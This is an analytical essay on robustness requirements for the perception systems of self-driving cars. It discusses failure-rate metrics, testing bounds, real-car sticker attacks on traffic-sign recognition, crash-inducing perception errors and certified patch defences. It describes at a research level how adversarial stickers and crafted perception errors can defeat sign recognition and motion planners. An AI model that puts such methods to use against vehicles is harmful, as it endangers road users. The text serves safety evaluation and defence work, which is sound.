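At 30 miles per hour with a one-second reaction time, a car's calculated stopping distance is 25.84 metres on dry asphalt and 50.72 metres on wet asphalt. A car that first recognises a stop sign from 40 metres away can therefore stop in time on a dry road but not on a wet one.

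Vassilev and colleagues require confidence in the stop sign to be above a threshold while the car is still farther away than its stopping distance. They chose the threshold for this scenario and say that it is not a universal safety benchmark. They apply it to the average confidence of five detectors, which can hide the failure of one. If four detectors have 90% confidence and the one that a particular car uses has zero, the average is still 72%. They tested fog, low sun and partly hidden signs, not perturbations optimised to cause errors, so meeting the criterion would not establish a floor under attack.

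### Turning attack results into failure rates

Engineers already have numerical limits for other safety-critical parts. Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2023), in *Safety-critical computer vision*, compared attacked image classifiers with these limits and concluded that every configuration they tested fell far short.

They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a smaller network on MNIST, and combined them with a range of defences. Most of these made simple changes to the input or output, such as adding noise or rounding the reported confidences. They then ran eight attacks on 100 pictures, with a budget of only ten iterations, and calculated

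failure rate = misclassified pictures / seconds of processing time.

The limits come from the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. Meyers and colleagues converted them from failures per hour to failures per second and treated the two strictest levels as acceptable. In continuous operation, these levels allow fewer than 10⁻¹¹ failures per second, or about one every 3,000 years. The attacked networks failed about 0.1 times per second on MNIST and 100 times per second on CIFAR-10.

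This conversion is invalid because the failure rate depends on the speed of the test computer. A network that misclassifies 50 of 100 pictures in half a second has a rate of 100 failures per second. On a computer ten times slower, the same errors give a rate of 10 failures per second. At the same accuracy, the rate would fall below 10⁻¹¹ only if the network took more than about 1,600 years per picture.

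Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that faster hardware raises the rate. They also found that defences improved the rate mainly by taking longer, not by preventing errors. For a component that acts only on demand, such as a program that reads medical scans, the natural measure is the share of demands on which it fails, which has no time unit.

Their estimate for unattacked pictures, about 10⁻⁴ failures per second, has a similar problem. It is based on clean accuracies of 99.96% on MNIST and 99.83% on CIFAR-10, but the share of wrong answers equals a failure rate per second only if the network handles one picture per second. The CIFAR-10 figure is also higher than the 99.5% of the best undefended model in Bunzel's 2026 collection, so it is hard to accept as a test score for this network.

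A meaningful rate has to describe the machine in use. For missed stop signs, it would be

signs per hour × share altered × share of altered signs missed × share of misses that cause a crash.

Suppose a car passes ten stop signs per hour, attackers have altered one sign in 100,000, the car misses half of the altered signs, and one miss in ten causes a crash. It would then have 5 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per hour, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per second, which is 140 times the limit. If attackers had altered only one sign in 100 million, the rate would be 1.4 × 10⁻¹² per second, and the same car would meet the limit. Meyers and colleagues' formula has no term for how often attacks occur, so it gives the same result for both cases.

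The tested networks would still be unacceptable if an attacker altered every picture. At one decision per second, even one error in a million decisions would be 100,000 times the limit. But the paper doesn't rule out other networks meeting a reasonable floor. It left out the certified methods described earlier, and its patch attack could cover anything from 3% of a picture to all of it.

### How much testing can show

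A test on 100 pictures can show that a system fails a strict limit, but it can't show that a system passes. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |
| 3 billion | about one in a billion |

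A system that passes 10,000 trials without a failure could still fail as often as three times in every 10,000. A single failure in those trials would raise that limit to about 4.7 in 10,000. To bring the limit down to 10⁻⁹ failures per second, a tester would need about 95 years of operation without a failure, although that time could be split across many cars.

The trials also have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 frames per second produces 10,000 frames in under six minutes, but frames that show the same few signs in the same light support a much weaker conclusion than 10,000 separate encounters.

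The bound no longer applies when an attacker chooses the trials. If one sticker design in 100,000 fools a car, a tester who tries 10,000 random designs will probably see no failures. An attacker who finds that design can use it every time.

In an extreme case from Sutton and colleagues' comparison of attacks and random noise, described earlier, the attack changed the label of 94.7% of the test pictures for one pair of traffic signs, while noise up to twice as large changed none of them. If a picture shows no failures in 2,000 random draws, its failure rate under random noise is below 0.15% with 95% confidence, even if an attack can change its label.

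Running an attack in each trial is much better than drawing random noise, but the bound applies only to that attack. If PGD fails on 10,000 randomly chosen pictures, the tester can conclude that it would succeed on at most 0.03% of similar pictures. A stronger attack might succeed on many more. A proof of robustness for each test picture removes this problem, leaving only the uncertainty from sampling the pictures.

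### Attacks on real cars

Critics can reasonably object that a floor within a norm ball wouldn't cover realistic attacks on road signs. A sticker, for example, exceeds any small ℓ∞ budget. This is a good reason to choose a different threat model, but not to go without a floor.

Stickers and printed signs can fool perception systems outside the laboratory. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches still worked after printing and in real scenes. Both reports come from the attacks' developers, who have an interest in showing that the attacks work.

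Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a more independent test, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) and presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years and used stickers to try to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from them. They reproduced three earlier attacks and optimised each against two publicly available detectors, since they had no access to the cars' software. One car could read both kinds of sign and the others only one, so there were five sign-reading functions to test and 30 combinations of attack, detector and function.

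Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked. In the original papers, the same three attacks succeeded 51.6% of the time on average when transferred to an unfamiliar detector.

| Function | Attacks that worked, out of six | Does the car remember the sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 | Yes |
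| Car 4, speed limit | 0 | Yes |

An attacker would not choose one of the six attacks at random. Against the second car's stop-sign function, two attacks worked in all three runs, so its accuracy under the worst of the six was zero, which the average of 6.67% does not show.

The failed attacks are also limited evidence of safety. With three runs per combination, a sticker that works 63% of the time would still fail all three runs about one time in 20. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, and an attacker who bought the same car could keep improving the sticker. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is probably too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

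Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory explains part of the low success rate. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it, whereas an attack that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there needs to work only once.

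If an attack works with probability p at each of n independent moments, it hides a sign at every moment with probability pⁿ and creates a false sign at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten moments and p = 90%, these probabilities are 35% and almost 100%. With p = 50%, they are 0.1% and 99.9%. Real moments are not independent, because a sticker that works from 20 metres will often work from 19 metres too. Even so, when Wang and colleagues accounted for memory of signs already detected, the success rates of hiding attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90%, approximately, to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the detector.

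Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the first car resisted all six attacks without remembering signs, and the only car that any attack fooled did remember them. Memory also makes false signs easier to create, so a developer who added memory to meet a floor for hidden signs might fail a floor for false signs.

### From a misread sign to a crash

A car can recover from some perception errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* describes earlier work in which attacks caused more than 70% of detections to fail but had no effect on the complete driving system, which also tracks objects and plans a route. Low accuracy under attack therefore doesn't prove that a car is dangerous.

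High accuracy doesn't prove that a perception system is safe. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, looked for perception errors that barely affect the usual scores but make a simulated car crash. Their program first removes one nearby car at a time from the planner's input to find which omissions cause a collision. It then makes the omission as brief as possible and adjusts the remaining errors to raise the perception score while still causing the collision.

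The method found such errors for two planners, across five urban and motorway scenarios. For example, if ten cars are in view for 20 seconds and the system misses one of them for two seconds, it has still detected 99% of what it should, but those two seconds may be when the self-driving car has to brake. Sadeghi and colleagues report that the errors are isolated among the planner's possible inputs, so random testing would probably miss most of them.

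Other sensors can also catch a mistake. Suppose a car follows the majority of three sensors, each of which independently misses an obstacle 1% of the time. The car misses about 0.03% of obstacles. If an attacker blinds the camera, both remaining sensors have to detect the obstacle, and the car misses about 2%. That is still far safer than relying on the blinded camera alone, but the failure rate is 67 times as high as before the attack. If one object can fool two of the sensors, the majority is always wrong about that object.

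There may be no second sensor to check a camera's reading of a traffic sign, since radar can't read the number on a speed limit sign. A map can help with permanent signs, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that maps may not show temporary ones, such as those near construction zones and school buses.

Meyers and colleagues read the safety standards as requiring each component to meet the limit on its own, so they left out defences that use a second network to detect attacks. This reading would give developers no credit for redundancy. It would stop them from excusing a weak classifier by pointing to a backup that the same attack defeats, but it would also rule out a car whose sensors do protect one another.

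### What a floor can cost

A strict floor can make a machine worse at its ordinary work. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021) trained networks to steer a robot using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with lasers. Some networks had to obey safety rules for every input in a stated range, which was wider at each level of strictness. These networks were immune to attacks within that range, but they did significantly worse than the ordinary network in seven test scenarios, and the strictest couldn't handle any of them.

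This is an old result about one robot, and the certified training methods described earlier have improved since, but the incentive it points to remains. A car that never moves would meet any collision requirement, so a requirement for performance under attack has to be paired with one for ordinary driving. The second requirement also partly answers the objection that worst-case scoring is too conservative, because a developer couldn't pass by giving up all useful performance.

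It also makes more sense to set the floor for the function people depend on, such as stopping at stop signs, rather than for the classifier alone. The developer could meet it with a more robust classifier, a second sensor or a memory for signs, but would have to show that the whole system meets the floor against an attacker who knows about every part. If nothing else would catch the classifier's errors, the classifier has to meet the floor by itself.

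### Certificates against patches

A developer can partly prove that a system meets a floor against sticker attacks. PatchCleanser, a 2022 defence that works with any classifier, covers parts of the picture with blank squares, called masks, so that at least one of them hides the sticker completely.

In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied a masking defence to German traffic signs, which have 43 classes. The attacker may place one square patch with any content anywhere on the picture, covering up to 2.4% of it, which is 5 × 5 pixels on a 32 × 32 picture. The defence uses 36 masks of 9 × 9 pixels, spaced five pixels apart in a 6 × 6 grid, so at least one always covers the patch.

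To certify a picture, the tester classifies the clean version under each of the 36 masks and each of the 630 pairs of masks. If all 666 answers are correct, no permitted patch can change the system's answer.

To see why, suppose an attacker adds a patch to a certified picture. One mask hides it completely. With this mask in place, the picture is identical to the clean picture under the same mask, so the classifier's answer is correct, and it stays correct when the system adds any second mask. The system doesn't know which mask this is, so it proceeds as follows:

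1. It classifies the picture under each single mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer, which must be correct because the answer under the hiding mask is.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and adds every possible second mask. If the answer never changes, it returns that answer. A wrong answer can't pass this check, because adding the hiding mask always produces the correct one.
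3. If no minority answer passes, it returns the majority answer. This must be correct, because otherwise the hiding mask would have been in the minority and would have passed.

The method certified almost nothing with an ordinary classifier. A single mask over the centre of a speed limit sign can hide the digits, making signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. On a small network, masks over the centre raised the error to 50–59%, compared with about 3% for masks at the border, and the method certified none of the 651 speed limit signs in the test. Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on pictures covered by random pairs of the same masks, with extra weight on the centre. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50.

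| | Ordinary training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy without the defence | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Clean accuracy with the defence | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Certified accuracy | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy under a patch attack, with the defence | 74.6% | 85.7% |

The better system's true robust accuracy on these pictures is between 60.0%, the certified share, and 85.7%, its accuracy under attack. The upper figure may be much too high, because the attack targeted the classifier without the defence. The test used 2,000 pictures, so the certified share of similar pictures is probably at least 58%. That estimate doesn't account for variation between training runs, because Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once.

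A certified accuracy of 60% is far above the 2.3% expected from random guessing, but far below the 99% that the classifier needed to beat the fallback in the earlier example. The guarantee also covers only one patch, which can be at most about 12 centimetres across on a 75-centimetre-wide sign that fills the picture. An attacker who uses two stickers or a larger one is outside the threat model.

The 666 classifications per picture are also a burden for a car that has to react quickly. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masks, arranged so that exactly k of them hide each possible patch. Its reported certified accuracy is up to 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a smaller dataset.

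If the answers disagree and one class gets exactly k votes, their system returns that class. This rule seems unsafe for some classifiers. Suppose there are 36 masks, k is 4, and a patch on a stop sign is at least partly visible in 32 of the masked pictures. If the patch fools the classifier on exactly four of those 32, "speed limit" gets four votes and "stop" gets 32, and the rule returns "speed limit". PatchCleanser uses a second round to rule out cases like this, so the higher figures need an independent check.

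Certification of this kind also needs a clean picture with a known label. A car on the road has neither, so the 60% measures how often the system is safe on test pictures, not whether the car's current answer can be trusted. *MRCert* (2026) claims to be the first mask-based defence that can certify the correct label for a picture that already contains a patch.

### What laws and standards ask for

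Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate, but it sets no minimum accuracy under attack. The article doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws, but the EU must take its requirements into account when writing new rules under those laws.

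Pavlitska and colleagues reviewed how the main technical standards treat the weaknesses of neural networks:

| Document | What it covers, according to the review |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in vehicle electronics, with no explicit mention of neural networks |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a fault, with no explicit mention of neural networks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in vehicles, recommending redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data |
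| ISO/IEC TR 24029 | Methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks |
| ANSI/UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicles, naming adversarial vulnerability and requiring rigorous justification of safety claims |

The review mentions no numerical floor under attack in any of the documents it covers, but it summarises each in only a sentence or two, so one of them could still set one. Anyone claiming that no official document sets such a floor would also need to check the draft European standards meant to spell out Article 15 and the guidance of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.

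Pavlitska and colleagues also work through the risk assessments that two of the automotive standards prescribe. One threat is a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network classify the road as empty. They rate the feasibility as medium, because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle, but the impact as high, so the overall risk is high. The safety goal they derive for such attacks is to ensure that perception models are robust against adversarial manipulation. This goal specifies neither a perturbation budget nor an accuracy, so testers can't use it as a pass mark until someone sets both.
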